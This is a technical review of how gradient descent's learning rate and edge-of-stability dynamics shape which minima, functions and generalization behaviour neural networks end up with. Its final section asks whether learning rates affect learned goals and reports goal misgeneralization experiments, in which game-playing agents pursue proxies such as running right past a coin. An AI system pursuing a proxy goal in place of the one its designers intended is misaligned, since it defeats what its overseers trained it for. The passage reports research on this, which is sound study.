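The same folding happens around the surface in the full parameter space. With one weight in each vector, gradient descent stretches and folds a region containing the surface so that it covers the original region three times and extends beyond it. Each point in the region can therefore be reached in one step from three points, in two steps from nine, and so on. As the number of steps grows, these starting points come close to every part of the surface. Any small patch around a point on the surface therefore contains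 points that lead to quite different places, including minima of every sharpness.

Just inside the surface, D is tiny and the error moves almost as it does on the surface. A small gap between two runs triples at each step on average. If η is small, D grows by an average factor of about 2.6 per step, which carries the run away from the surface. Starting ten times closer to the surface adds only two or three steps of irregular motion. The run converges once the error is small and D is above 2.

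Part of this mechanism extends beyond the product of two weights. For networks with polynomial activation functions, Liang and Montúfar prove that gradient descent also covers regions of parameter space in this regular way for all but finitely many learning rates, after removing a set of zero volume. For the folding argument to apply, a region's image must also cover the region itself, which they don't prove.

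### What remains of the preference for flat minima

Liang and Montúfar conclude that gradient descent with near-critical steps has no simple bias towards flat, balanced or small-norm solutions. The proofs in the previous section show that large steps favour balanced, flatter minima. Both results are correct in the model with a dot product because they apply to different starting points and learning rates.

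| Outcome | Which starting points | Which learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Final sharpness at most 2/η | almost all that converge | any |
| Imbalance never grows (one weight per vector) | those whose errors stay below √2/η in size | usually well below critical |
| Final sharpness in any chosen part of the range from 2\|y\| to 2/η | a set of positive volume near every point of the surface | near critical |
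| Final sharpness above 2/η, or the saddle | exceptional points with zero total volume | any, but such points also lie arbitrarily close to the surface |

Gradient descent from a random starting point therefore still avoids the very sharp minima, but near the critical step size there is no guarantee about where below 2/η its final sharpness will lie. Runs converge to the theorem's arbitrarily unbalanced minima only in the exceptional case where they land on them exactly.

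The guarantee fails because each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − e², so the imbalance grows whenever |e| exceeds √2. Near the surface, e ranges over the whole interval from −2 to 2, and |e| exceeds √2 on about half the steps of a long run.

The selected minimum becomes unpredictable when the learning rate is close enough to its critical value, and how close depends on the starting point. From u = 4.2 and v = 0.6, the imbalance never grows at η = 0.1. At η = 0.2, one error slightly exceeds the limit, but the endpoint still changes little between η = 0.2 and 0.21. Large changes in the endpoint between neighbouring learning rates appear within about 3% of the critical value. Kreisler and colleagues' theorem on falling sharpness can cover this starting point only up to about η = 0.163, because above that value the gradient flow solution is too sharp to meet the theorem's conditions.

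### A penalty makes the boundary fractal

Training often includes a penalty on the size of the parameters. Liang and Montúfar add ½γ(|u|² + |v|²) to the loss, where γ is the strength of the penalty. If γ is smaller than |y|, the only minima are balanced, and they all have the same norm. If the target y is positive and each vector has one weight, there are two minima, u = v = √(y − γ) and u = v = −√(y − γ).

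At suitable values of γ and η, the penalty makes it harder to predict whether a run converges at all, even though it leaves a smaller choice of minima. The boundary of convergence is smooth without the penalty, but adding it creates spikes on ever smaller scales. After allowing for symmetries, the boundary then consists of three smaller copies of itself. For a target of 0, Liang and Montúfar prove that one spike extends to infinity. Runs can converge from arbitrarily far away if u·v starts extremely close to zero, probably because the penalty then has time to shrink the weights before the error grows. Folding makes repeated copies of this spike.

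The box-counting dimension measures this roughness. Covering a smooth curve with boxes of width ε takes about 1/ε boxes, while covering this boundary takes about 1/ε^1.249. The exponent 1.249 is an estimate from a simulation with y = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and η = 1, using boxes between 1/4 and 1/256 of the picture's width, a fairly narrow range of scales. If it is right, knowing the starting point a thousand times more precisely would make wrong predictions about convergence about 180 times rarer, compared with 1,000 times rarer for a smooth boundary.

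Runs that converge to a minimum end at either the nearest or the farthest one. Near infinitely many points on the boundary, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point changes which one the run reaches. A small enough step size removes this uncertainty. Let Q be the denominator of the start-dependent limit in the formula for η*. For almost every starting point, gradient descent converges if η is below 8/(4γ + Q), and it reaches the nearest minimum if η is below half that limit. For y = 1, γ = 0.1 and u = v = 3, these limits are 0.247 and 0.123. Above 0.123, the first step from this starting point changes the sign of both weights.

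The nearest and farthest minima have the same weights with opposite signs, so u·v is the same at both. Without the penalty, u·v is likewise the same at every minimum. The theorems therefore describe unpredictability in the parameters but not in the learned function.

### Tests on deep ReLU networks

Liang and Montúfar also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They used full-batch gradient descent with squared error for up to 5,000 steps, varying only the learning rate and starting from the same weights each time. The final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η at smaller learning rates, but jumped around almost the whole range below 2/η at larger ones, as the theorem for two vectors would suggest. The norm of the final weights also became erratic. Training with cross-entropy or momentum also gave a predictable range of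 learning rates followed by an erratic one, although with momentum the sharpness in the predictable range didn't follow the expected threshold closely.

In another experiment, they fixed η at 0.05 and trained a network with 25 units per hidden layer from 90,000 starting points on a two-dimensional slice of parameter space. The slice covered a region where some runs diverged. The starting points that led to low loss, poor solutions and divergence formed intricate, fractal-looking patterns, both with and without a penalty on the weights. The final sharpness varied widely below its limit of 40.

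These networks have nonlinear units and were trained on real images, but they used only 50 examples, far fewer than in ordinary training. The pictures are consistent with folding, but other causes of sensitivity could produce similar patterns.

### The boundary between success and divergence

The boundary can also be fractal when the starting weights are fixed and only the learning rates vary. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units on random data, with a separate learning rate for each layer. He ran it for 500 or 1,000 steps at every point on a fine grid of the two learning rates, then repeatedly doubled the magnification around part of the boundary between convergence and divergence. New detail kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude, until the magnification reached the limits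 of numerical precision.

Sohl-Dickstein found this in all six set-ups he tried, which included tanh and ReLU units, a linear network, a single training example and minibatches. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which studies similar boundaries in transformers, reports that his estimated dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 and that he counted a run as converged if its average loss over the last 20 steps was below its starting loss. A run on the converged side of the boundary may therefore have learned little.

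Even a simple loss can have a fractal boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds a cosine ripple to simple losses and finds that the boundary is fractal once the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex. A network's boundary can also be smooth in places. Sohl-Dickstein points out that if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the output layer trains, so the problem becomes linear regression, which has a smooth boundary.

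Unpredictability matters in practice because the best learning rates are typically near the edge of instability, as Sohl-Dickstein notes. An automatic search for good settings therefore tends to move towards the region where small changes have the most effect.

### Tiny perturbations early in training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested sensitivity at ordinary learning rates, without looking for the critical one. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 25,000 steps, with warm-up over the first 2%. At a chosen step they copied the network, changed one copy slightly and continued training both with the same batches in the same order, the same random image augmentations and deterministic arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the two copies stayed identical.

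To compare the final networks, they averaged the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss barrier, the largest rise in training loss above the level expected from the two networks' own losses. A barrier near zero suggests that the networks lie in the same valley.

| When the change was made | Size of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At initialization | 0.01% of the initial weights' scale | large barrier |
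| At initialization | a single weight | large barrier |
| 0.5% of the way through training | the same small changes | much smaller barrier |
| Halfway through training | 10% of the initial weights' scale | some barrier; smaller changes gave none |

Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units produce the same output, but there could still be a barrier between them. Reordering the units to match the two networks as closely as possible didn't lower the barriers. The networks' internal responses to images also differed more when the barrier was higher, which suggests that the networks had learned to process images differently.

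Training became less sensitive with a warm-up ten times as long, batches four times as large, or a wider, shallower network. Combining the longer warm-up with the wider network helped further but didn't remove the sensitivity at initialization. Pre-trained networks were usually much more stable, though more pre-training didn't always help. On two language tasks, a BERT model was most sensitive when fine-tuning started from its last pre-training checkpoint.

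### Large steps, random batches and random weights

Kwok and colleagues used the same batches in the same order for both runs, so their results show that SGD can amplify a tiny difference in weights even when the batches don't differ. The results don't show that large steps cause the amplification. It was strongest at the start of warm-up, when the learning rate was lowest, and neither the distance between the networks nor the loss barrier between them grew exponentially, although a simple linear theory of chaos predicts exponential growth. Where the loss curves downwards, nearby runs can separate at any learning rate. The benefit of a longer warm-up suggests that the learning rate contributes, but a clean test would repeat the experiment with much smaller steps over the same total training time.

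In Liang and Montúfar's model, the unpredictability comes from finite steps. The model has no batches, and gradient flow preserves the imbalance, so its endpoint changes smoothly with the starting point. When each vector has one weight, Liang and Montúfar prove that no continuous quantity can stay constant along every gradient descent run unless it has the same value everywhere, so no conserved quantity like the imbalance can predict the endpoint.

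Their tests on deep networks also have no batch noise. The experiment that varies only η isolates the effect of the learning rate better than the one that varies the initial weights, because it also shows that the selected minimum is predictable over a range of smaller learning rates from the same initial weights.

### When the distribution is easier to predict than the run

The folding that makes the endpoint of a single run unpredictable can make the distribution of endpoints over many runs predictable. Suppose a million runs start in a tiny patch just inside the surface of the ellipsoid. Each step triples the differences between their angles θ, so after enough steps the runs are spread almost evenly over all angles, wherever the patch was. The fraction of runs that end in any given range of sharpness should then depend little on the patch's location. This requires the patch to be close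 enough to the surface that the runs spread out before they leave it.

Here almost every run converges, and the distribution is over the minima the runs reach, whereas in Kong and Tao's limiting distribution the runs never settle. Liang and Montúfar prove that the distribution over minima covers the whole range of sharpness from 2|y| to 2/η, but they leave open whether it is even or concentrated in part of that range.

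In larger networks, some properties of the result vary little even when the weights differ. When Kwok and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, tiny perturbations often sent otherwise identical runs to different valleys, but average test accuracy was between 88% and 90% in every training set-up.

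## Do the selected solutions compute different, or better, functions?

In the product of two weights, every minimum computes the same function, so the learning rate can't improve the model's predictions by changing which minimum gradient descent reaches. But in linear regression with more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly and give different predictions on new inputs.

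At every stable learning rate, plain gradient descent that starts with all coefficients at zero converges to the list with the smallest sum of squares. The learning rate affects which list it reaches if each coefficient c is the product of two trained weights, c = uv. This model, a diagonal linear network, can compute the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but training selects different ones.

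### Sparse solutions and flat solutions

In *Mind the Drift*, Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) start every u at a small positive number and every v at zero. Under gradient flow, the network then ends close to the solution with the smallest norm, here the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This solution is usually sparse, with most coefficients at or near zero.

Their main example has two training examples and three features. The features take the values (√2, 0), (0, √2) and (1, 1) on the two examples, and both targets are 3.1. Two of the exact fits are:

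| | Sparse | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0, 0, 3.1 | 2.19, 2.19, 0 |
| Norm | 3.1 | 4.38 |
| Lowest sharpness of any weights with these coefficients | 6.2 | 4.38 |
| Output for a new input (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.19 |

The sparse solution has the smaller norm but the higher sharpness, so gradient descent can't minimize both. It is stable at η = 0.3, where the stability limit 2/η is 6.67, but unstable at η = 0.4, where the limit is 5. All exact fits lie on the straight line through the sparse and spread-out solutions, and the sharpness drops below 5 only after 66% of the way from the sparse solution to the spread-out one. In the simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, the run at 0.3 ended closer to the sparse solution, while the run at 0.4 oscillated and put more weight on the first two features.

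The gradients during training determine which of the stable solutions the run reaches. Let z be η times the gradient of the loss with respect to one coefficient. Each step multiplies u² − v² for that coefficient by 1 − z², the same rule that shrank the imbalance in the two-weight network. Sanyal and colleagues show that a run that converges minimizes a penalty on the coefficients. If u starts at √2·s, a positive coefficient c well above its starting scale contributes approximately

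½c[ln(2c/s²) − 1 + Q + D]

When s is tiny, the logarithm is large and nearly the same for every coefficient, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the norm. Q (the Gain) and D (the Drift) are the corrections for finite steps. Each step adds −ln|1 − z²| to Q and ln|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z to D.

The Gain raises the penalty on coefficients with large gradients, which are often the ones that the sparse solution needs. The Drift depends on the sign of z, and it lowers the penalty on a coefficient while gradient descent is steadily increasing that coefficient. At η = 0.3, the first step has z = −0.93 for the third feature and −0.66 for the other two. The Gain from this step adds 2.00 to the penalty on the third coefficient and 0.57 to the penalty on each of the others. The spread-out solution needs √2 times as much total coefficient, so the comparison is 2.00 for the sparse solution against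 0.80 for the spread-out one. With the Drift included, it is 0.54 against 0.43. The Drift cancels about 90% of the disadvantage that this step's Gain gives the sparse solution.

At the edge of stability, z changes sign at nearly every step, so the contributions to the Drift cancel. The Gain keeps growing, which favours the spread-out solution. According to Sanyal and colleagues, Even and colleagues (2023) had already shown that the Gain can make solutions less sparse, but their convergence guarantees didn't cover the edge of stability.

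In a larger test, Sanyal and colleagues used 48 observations of 768 features, only four of which affected the target. They trained at η = 0.35 for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, and then at 0.05. Neither full-batch gradient descent nor SGD recovered the four coefficients accurately, even after the learning rate dropped. A modified update that shifts the Gain onto coefficients with small gradients came much closer. The edge of stability made the learned function worse here because the true function was sparse. It could have helped if the true function had depended on many features.

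### A step size below which a network can't filter noise

Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, give an example where large steps improve the function. Each input has 200 coordinates of random noise with standard deviation 1. One randomly chosen coordinate also contains a signal of 3 or −3, and the network has to report its sign. The network is

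a₊ Σ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a₋ Σ ReLU(−xᵢ + b)

where the sums run over the coordinates. If the bias b is negative, each unit ignores inputs below a threshold, which removes much of the noise. Ahn and colleagues trained this network on 300 examples with logistic loss, at many learning rates. They stopped every run when the number of steps times η reached 10, so that the larger steps didn't simply take training further. The bias fell substantially, and test accuracy improved, only at learning rates above about 0.0006.

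The ordinary stability threshold explains this number. Early in training, the behaviour depends mainly on b and on A = d(a₊ + a₋), where d is the number of coordinates. Ahn and colleagues approximate the loss by ℓ(A·g(b)). Here ℓ is a symmetric version of the logistic loss with curvature ¼ at zero, and g(b) is the average output of a unit that receives only noise. Every b gives a minimum if A = 0, and the curvature along A there is g(b)²/4. The effective learning rate for A is 2d²η, so the minimum is stable when

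2d²η × g(b)²/4 < 2

At b = 0, g(b)² is 1/(2π), which gives η < 8π/d², or 0.00063 for 200 coordinates.

Below this threshold, A settles at zero and b barely moves. Above it, A oscillates, and each swing lowers b and therefore the curvature, until the swings can die out. This is self-stabilization, but here the flatter minimum computes a different function. At η = 0.0025, about four times the threshold, stability requires b to fall to about −0.5. That bias halves the average output from noise but reduces a signal of 3 by only a sixth.

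The proof covers only the simplified loss. Ahn and colleagues also observed falling biases and an uneven loss in a larger two-layer network and in a ResNet trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, so the same process may occur in those networks.

The step size doesn't always affect the final function in this way. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* trains two ReLU units to give a positive output at x = −1 and x = 1 and a negative one at x = 0. Their input weights are w and −w, and they share a bias b. If the run stays in the region where |w| > |b|, its output between −1 and 1 after t steps approaches

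(2|x| − 1) ln(ηt) + (1 − |x|) ln 3

for every constant learning rate. Doubling η has the same long-run effect as training for twice as many steps. The decision boundary always approaches |x| = ½, and b tends to zero. Too large a step can switch both units off permanently, after which the network misclassifies at least one point. The learning rate therefore affects whether this network learns the task, but not where a successful run puts the boundary.

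The difference probably comes from the minima of the two losses. The simplified loss of Ahn and colleagues has a minimum at every value of the bias, and a run can stop at any stable one. The three-point classifier's loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the weights keep growing and all successful runs converge to the same boundary.

### How a limit on sharpness smooths a curve

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input, stability limits how rough the learned function can be. The function's graph consists of straight pieces, and a unit with input weight w and output weight v creates one bend, where the slope changes by |vw|. A curve that zigzags through noisy data needs many large changes of slope.

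Suppose the network fits every example exactly under squared error. Its sharpness is then at least the squared length of the average gradient of its output over the examples. For one unit, let p be the fraction of examples on which it is active and D the average distance of those examples from its bend. The average gradient is |w|pD for the output weight and vp for the unit's bias. Since a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, these two numbers contribute at least 2|vw|p²D to the squared length. A stable minimum has sharpness of at most 2/η, so

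Σ |vw|p²D ≤ 1/η

with the sum over all units. Mulayoff and colleagues (2021) introduced bounds of this kind, and Qiao and colleagues (2024) studied the case of noisy labels.

If 100 examples are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with labels that alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, a function that fits them all has to change slope by about 20 at nearly every example. The left-hand side of the bound is then at least about 60, so this fit is stable only for η below about 1/60, or 0.017. At a larger learning rate, gradient descent can't settle on this perfect fit.

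The bound is much weaker near the ends of the data. A unit that is active to the right of its bend has p²D = 0.125 if the bend is at 0, but only 0.001 if it is at 0.8. The bend at 0.8 could therefore be 125 times as large as the bend at 0.

This result partly answers an objection by Dinh and colleagues (2017), who argued that high sharpness doesn't imply a bad function, because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights changes the sharpness but not the function. But rescaling also leaves the product vw unchanged, so it can't bring the sharpness below the bound for that function. A rough function is therefore sharp however its weights are scaled, and a large learning rate rules it out.

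### Why a flat minimum can still memorize

The bound depends on p², so a unit that is active on very few examples can make a large bend and still satisfy the bound. With one input, a unit can isolate an example only at either end of the data, but this restriction can disappear when there are many inputs. For instance, if the examples lie on a sphere, a flat boundary can separate any one of them from the rest.

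A network can then give each example its own unit. Suppose there are N examples on a sphere of radius 1, with labels of 1 and −1, and each unit is active on only one example. Scaling the weights within each unit to minimize the sharpness brings it down to 2√2/N. For 10,000 examples, that is about 0.0003, and the minimum is stable at learning rates up to about 7,000. But the network has only memorized its training data, and it outputs zero for any new input that isn't close to a training example.

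Tongtong Liang and colleagues (2025) call this problem neural shattering in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, and their later work examines the role of data geometry. How much stability limits overfitting depends on how easily single units can isolate examples, not only on the number of inputs. If all the examples lie on a single line in a space with many dimensions, a unit can again isolate only the ones at the ends, and a bound like the one-dimensional one applies.

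The memorizing network shows that such minima exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. It does rule out any general argument that low sharpness alone leads to good predictions.

### Large steps or amplified noise?

Networks trained by SGD with a large initial learning rate often perform better on new data. A larger learning rate also amplifies the random differences between batches, which could be the real cause. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) argues that large steps lead to sparser features. Ahn and colleagues say that the paper explains the benefit with an approximate model of SGD's noise in diagonal linear networks. Full-batch training at the edge had the opposite effect in the three-feature example, so results about noisy training don't necessarily carry over to the edge of stability.

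Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2023), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, separated the two effects. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with three runs of each:

| Learning rate | Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 epochs | highest |
| 0.001 | each batch used ten times in a row, for the same number of steps as 2,000 ordinary epochs | intermediate |
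| 0.001 | 2,000 epochs | lowest |

Ten small steps on one batch move the weights about as far in that batch's direction as one large step, so repeating batches restores most of the noise. Repeating batches closed only part of the accuracy gap, which suggests that the size of the individual steps matters too, although repeating a batch doesn't reproduce the noise exactly.

Mohtashami and colleagues also removed the noise by using full-batch gradient descent, after first training the network with small steps for 20 epochs to bring it near a minimum. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss rose sharply at first and the weights moved in a different direction from the run at 0.001. The weights stayed on the new path even when the learning rate returned to 0.001 after 400 steps.

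A theorem in the same paper gives conditions for this kind of escape. Suppose a broad bowl of curvature 1 contains a narrow pit of curvature 10, far enough from the bowl's lowest point. Learning rates between 0.2 and 1 are unstable in the pit but stable in the bowl, so almost every run ends at the bottom of the bowl. With a small enough learning rate, a run that starts in the pit stays there. Mohtashami and colleagues leave open whether the minima that large steps avoid would generalize worse. Their full-batch experiment shows that large steps change the path of training, but they compare test accuracy only in the SGD experiment.

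### Which examples does the edge favour?

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) look at which training examples a network learns faster at the edge. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run in two. One copy kept η = 0.01 and stayed at the edge, while the other used half that rate, which doubled its threshold of 2/η. They compared the copies at equal values of η times the number of steps, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

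The training set included four groups of 50 examples:

| Group | Learned faster |
|---|---|
| Typical images of their class | away from the edge |
| Images near the boundary between the classes | away from the edge |
| Artificially exaggerated images with correct labels | at the edge |
| Typical images with wrong labels | at the edge |

Self-stabilization accounts for these differences. In the earlier notation, its push towards lower sharpness changes a group's average loss ℓ by approximately −η(α/β)∇ℓ·∇S per step. The group benefits if lowering the sharpness this way also lowers its loss. Kwag and colleagues measured this indirectly, by how closely the group's gradient aligned with the sharpest direction.

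They tested this explanation by changing the exaggerated images. They had originally moved every image in a class in the same direction, away from the other class. When they moved each image the same distance in a random direction, the gradients no longer lined up and most of the advantage disappeared. The group's gradient also has to stay large. With cross-entropy loss, it shrank once the network had learned the exaggerated images, and only the mislabelled images still benefited from the edge of stability.

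The same relationship appeared in unaltered images. The rank correlation between an image's distance from the centre of its class and its alignment with the sharpest direction was −0.11 before the edge of stability and 0.39 at the edge. The overall trade-off also appeared with other architectures and optimizers, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

Faster learning may help the network handle rare cases when the images are unusual but correctly labelled, but if they are mislabelled, the network is memorizing errors.

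Kwag and colleagues also compared the two copies on new images. When images near the class boundary dominated the sharpest direction, the copy at the edge was more accurate on 50 boundary images that had been slightly altered to fool it. When exaggerated images dominated instead, the copy away from the edge did better on this test, but the copy at the edge had a lower loss on strongly exaggerated images. These comparisons each used a single seed, so they are weaker evidence than the training results. Kwag and colleagues suggest that studies of flatness disagree partly because different examples dominate the sharpest direction in each study.

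### Generalization when training never settles

With a constant learning rate and random batches, a run may keep moving among many parameter values instead of settling at one minimum. Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, give an example with one parameter and two training examples, whose losses are w²/2 and w²/2 − w. At η = 2/3, each step of SGD randomly applies one of two rules:

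w → w/3 or w → w/3 + 2/3

In the long run, w moves around the Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The set consists of two copies of itself, each a third of the size, so its dimension is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. Both losses have curvature 1, so the stability threshold is η = 2, and the fractal comes from batch noise rather than instability.

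Camuto and colleagues prove that the generalization gap, the difference between training loss and loss on new data, is at most of order √(dimension × (ln n)²/n) for n examples, plus a smaller term. Many older bounds use the number of parameters instead of the dimension. The theorem assumes that each step brings nearby runs closer together on average, which may not hold at the edge of stability.

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, remove this requirement. They fix the sequence of batches and consider the set that all runs eventually approach, wherever they start. They call this set a random attractor. In the Cantor example, it is a single moving point, because each step shrinks the distance between any two runs to a third of what it was. If distances grow in some directions, the attractor can be a fractal.

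They measure its size with the sharpness dimension. A step stretches or shrinks small differences by a different factor in each direction. The calculation uses the logarithms of these factors, ranked from largest to smallest, with each rank given its highest value anywhere on the attractor, averaged over batches. These values are added in order for as long as the total isn't negative. The sharpness dimension is the number of values added, plus the total divided by the absolute value of the next one. For values of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, the total after two is 0.2 and the third would make it negative, so the dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.4 = 2.5. In this example, small areas can grow, but small volumes always shrink.

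The main term in Tuci and colleagues' bound on the gap is

2B√(4 × dimension × ln(1/δ)/n)

where B is the largest possible loss and δ is a small distance at which the proof covers the attractor. Another term measures how strongly the attractor depends on the training data. The theorem assumes a bounded loss and a smooth update, which excludes ordinary cross-entropy and ReLU networks.

The bound may also be too loose to be informative. The main term is smaller than B only if the dimension times ln(1/δ) is less than n/16. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the dimension would have to be below 3,750 even if ln(1/δ) were only 1. The smallest network that Tuci and colleagues trained on MNIST has 12,960 parameters. Most curvatures in a network are close to zero, so most of the λ values are too. The total may therefore become negative only after very many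 directions, which would make the dimension large.

The bound also doesn't explain why training at the edge of stability might be better than converging. It grows with the dimension, which is zero for a run that converges to an isolated stable minimum.

Tuci and colleagues tested whether the sharpness dimension predicts the gap, even where the bound is loose, by training the small MNIST network with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The sharpness dimension correlated most strongly with the gap, while λ₁ alone had a weak negative correlation. In a network with 278,800 parameters, several other measures did about as well when only the learning rate or only the batch size varied. They calculated the sharpness dimension from the curvatures at a trained network's final weights, so these experiments don't measure the attractor directly.

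Tuci and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on a small set of Wikipedia articles. Under AdamW, sharper models tended to have smaller gaps, and this correlation was strong. The sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across the three optimizers they tried. These results are evidence against using ordinary sharpness to predict how well a language model generalizes. They are weaker evidence against a benefit from stability, because Adam's stability threshold applies to preconditioned sharpness rather than ordinary sharpness.

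## What follows for the goals a trained system ends up with?

In this report, a system's goal is the outcome its behaviour is organised to bring about, as shown by what it does outside its training conditions. If the learning rate affects goals, it probably does so through a chain of four effects, and the evidence gets weaker along the chain.

| Effect | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rate changes what training settles into | proofs for small models, and measurements on image classifiers and language models | strong, although small batches or a falling learning rate can take a run away from the threshold |
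| This changes which minimum the run reaches | proofs for products of weights, and small classifiers whose final sharpness follows 2/η | strong for small networks |
| The new minimum computes a different function | no change in products of weights, but clear changes in some other small models and in image classifiers | mixed |
| The new function pursues a different goal | agents whose goals depend on their training levels, all trained at one learning rate | no direct evidence |

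A system's function can change without its goal changing. For example, a robot that gets better at recognising cups computes a new function, but its goal may still be to fetch cups.

### Instability during training is not a change of goal

Period doubling and chaos describe how the parameters move during training. In the two-weight network with equal weights, a run at η = 1.1 ends in a two-cycle, and the output for an input of 1 alternates between 0.66 and 1.25 while the target stays at 1. At larger learning rates the weights also jump between the two wells, but the network computes the same function at both minima.

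The deployed system uses a single parameter vector from the training run, usually one from after the learning rate has fallen. Unless the system keeps learning, it no longer follows the update map, so instability during training can affect its goal only through those parameters. A stable run can also produce an agent with an unintended goal if the training data reward two goals equally.

### Learning rates and misleading cues

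The most closely related experiments that vary the learning rate use image classifiers. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images with a misleading cue. One dataset consists of handwritten digits, and each digit has its own colour in 97.5% of the training images. A network that uses only colour can classify those images correctly, but it has to recognise shapes or memorise the exceptions to get the rest right. Colour and digit are unrelated in the test images, so test accuracy shows how far the network relies on shape.

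Barsbey and colleagues trained most of their networks at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly. They tried higher learning rates until training diverged or accuracy dropped sharply, and averaged the results over at least three random seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy over each range of learning rates.

| Task | Misleading cue | Network | Learning rates | Test accuracy |
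|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a digit | its colour | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% to 91.5% |
| Recognise a digit | its colour | fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% to 76.1% |
| Recognise the left of two digits | the brighter right digit | ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% to 95.7% |
| Recognise an object | a digit in the same image | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% to 47.5% |
| Recognise an object | a digit in the same image | fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% to 35.4% |

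Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, but the size of the effect depended a lot on the network. There was almost no effect in the fully connected network on the last task. With a pre-trained vision transformer and photographs of faces, where hair colour was the misleading cue, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't involve the stability threshold. Networks tend to learn the easy cue first, so early in training they get the exceptions wrong. Large steps make the outputs grow quickly, which makes these mistakes more confident. With cross-entropy, the loss on a confident mistake grows in proportion to the outputs, while the loss on a confident correct answer shrinks exponentially.

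Suppose a batch of images from two classes contains 2.5% exceptions, and the network always favours the class that the cue indicates by a margin of 2. The exceptions then account for 30% of the batch's loss. If the outputs triple, the exceptions account for 98% of the loss, and nearly the whole gradient works against the cue. In the experiments, the largest share of a batch's loss that came from exceptions correlated very strongly with final test accuracy.

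These results are good evidence that the learning rate can change the function a network learns, even when training accuracy is the same. They are weaker evidence about the edge of stability, because Barsbey and colleagues didn't compare the sharpness of their networks with 2/η, so it isn't clear which runs reached the threshold. Because of progressive sharpening, some of the runs at small learning rates may have reached it too. Changing the batch size or momentum also had nearly the same effect as changing the learning rate. On the coloured digits, accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 92.2% across learning rates, from 68.4% to 90.3% across batch sizes, and from 68.4% to 91.2% across momentum values. Batch noise may therefore explain part of the result.

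The effect can persist after the learning rate is lowered. Barsbey and colleagues started training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001. When they finished lowering it at step 1,000, only two passes through the data with batches of 100 images, the network kept almost all the benefit of training at 0.1 throughout.

A classifier that relies on colour is using the wrong feature, but it isn't pursuing a goal, so evidence about goals has to come from systems that act.

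### Agents that learn an unintended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that learn to play simple video games by trial and error. It uses "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. This can happen when some other outcome, called a proxy, goes along with the reward during training but not afterwards.

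In CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels. When they placed the coin at random, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still skillfully avoiding the obstacles. They also let the agent pass through the wall at the end. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

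Three other games gave similar results:

- The agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, it went to the corner anyway.
- The agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, in a sample of 102.
- The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys that it had no use for.

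In each game the behaviour was consistent across random seeds. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue it. But all these agents trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0005, so the experiments can't show whether a different learning rate would have led to different goals.

The mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues propose amplifies the exceptions to a misleading cue. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, there are no exceptions to amplify, so a larger learning rate would have to change the goal in some other way. If the coin is elsewhere in 2% of levels, a larger learning rate might make a difference. But an agent that learns by trial and error may not respond like a classifier. A classifier is given the correct answer for every exception, whereas an agent that confidently runs past the coin seldom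 finds out that touching it brings a reward.

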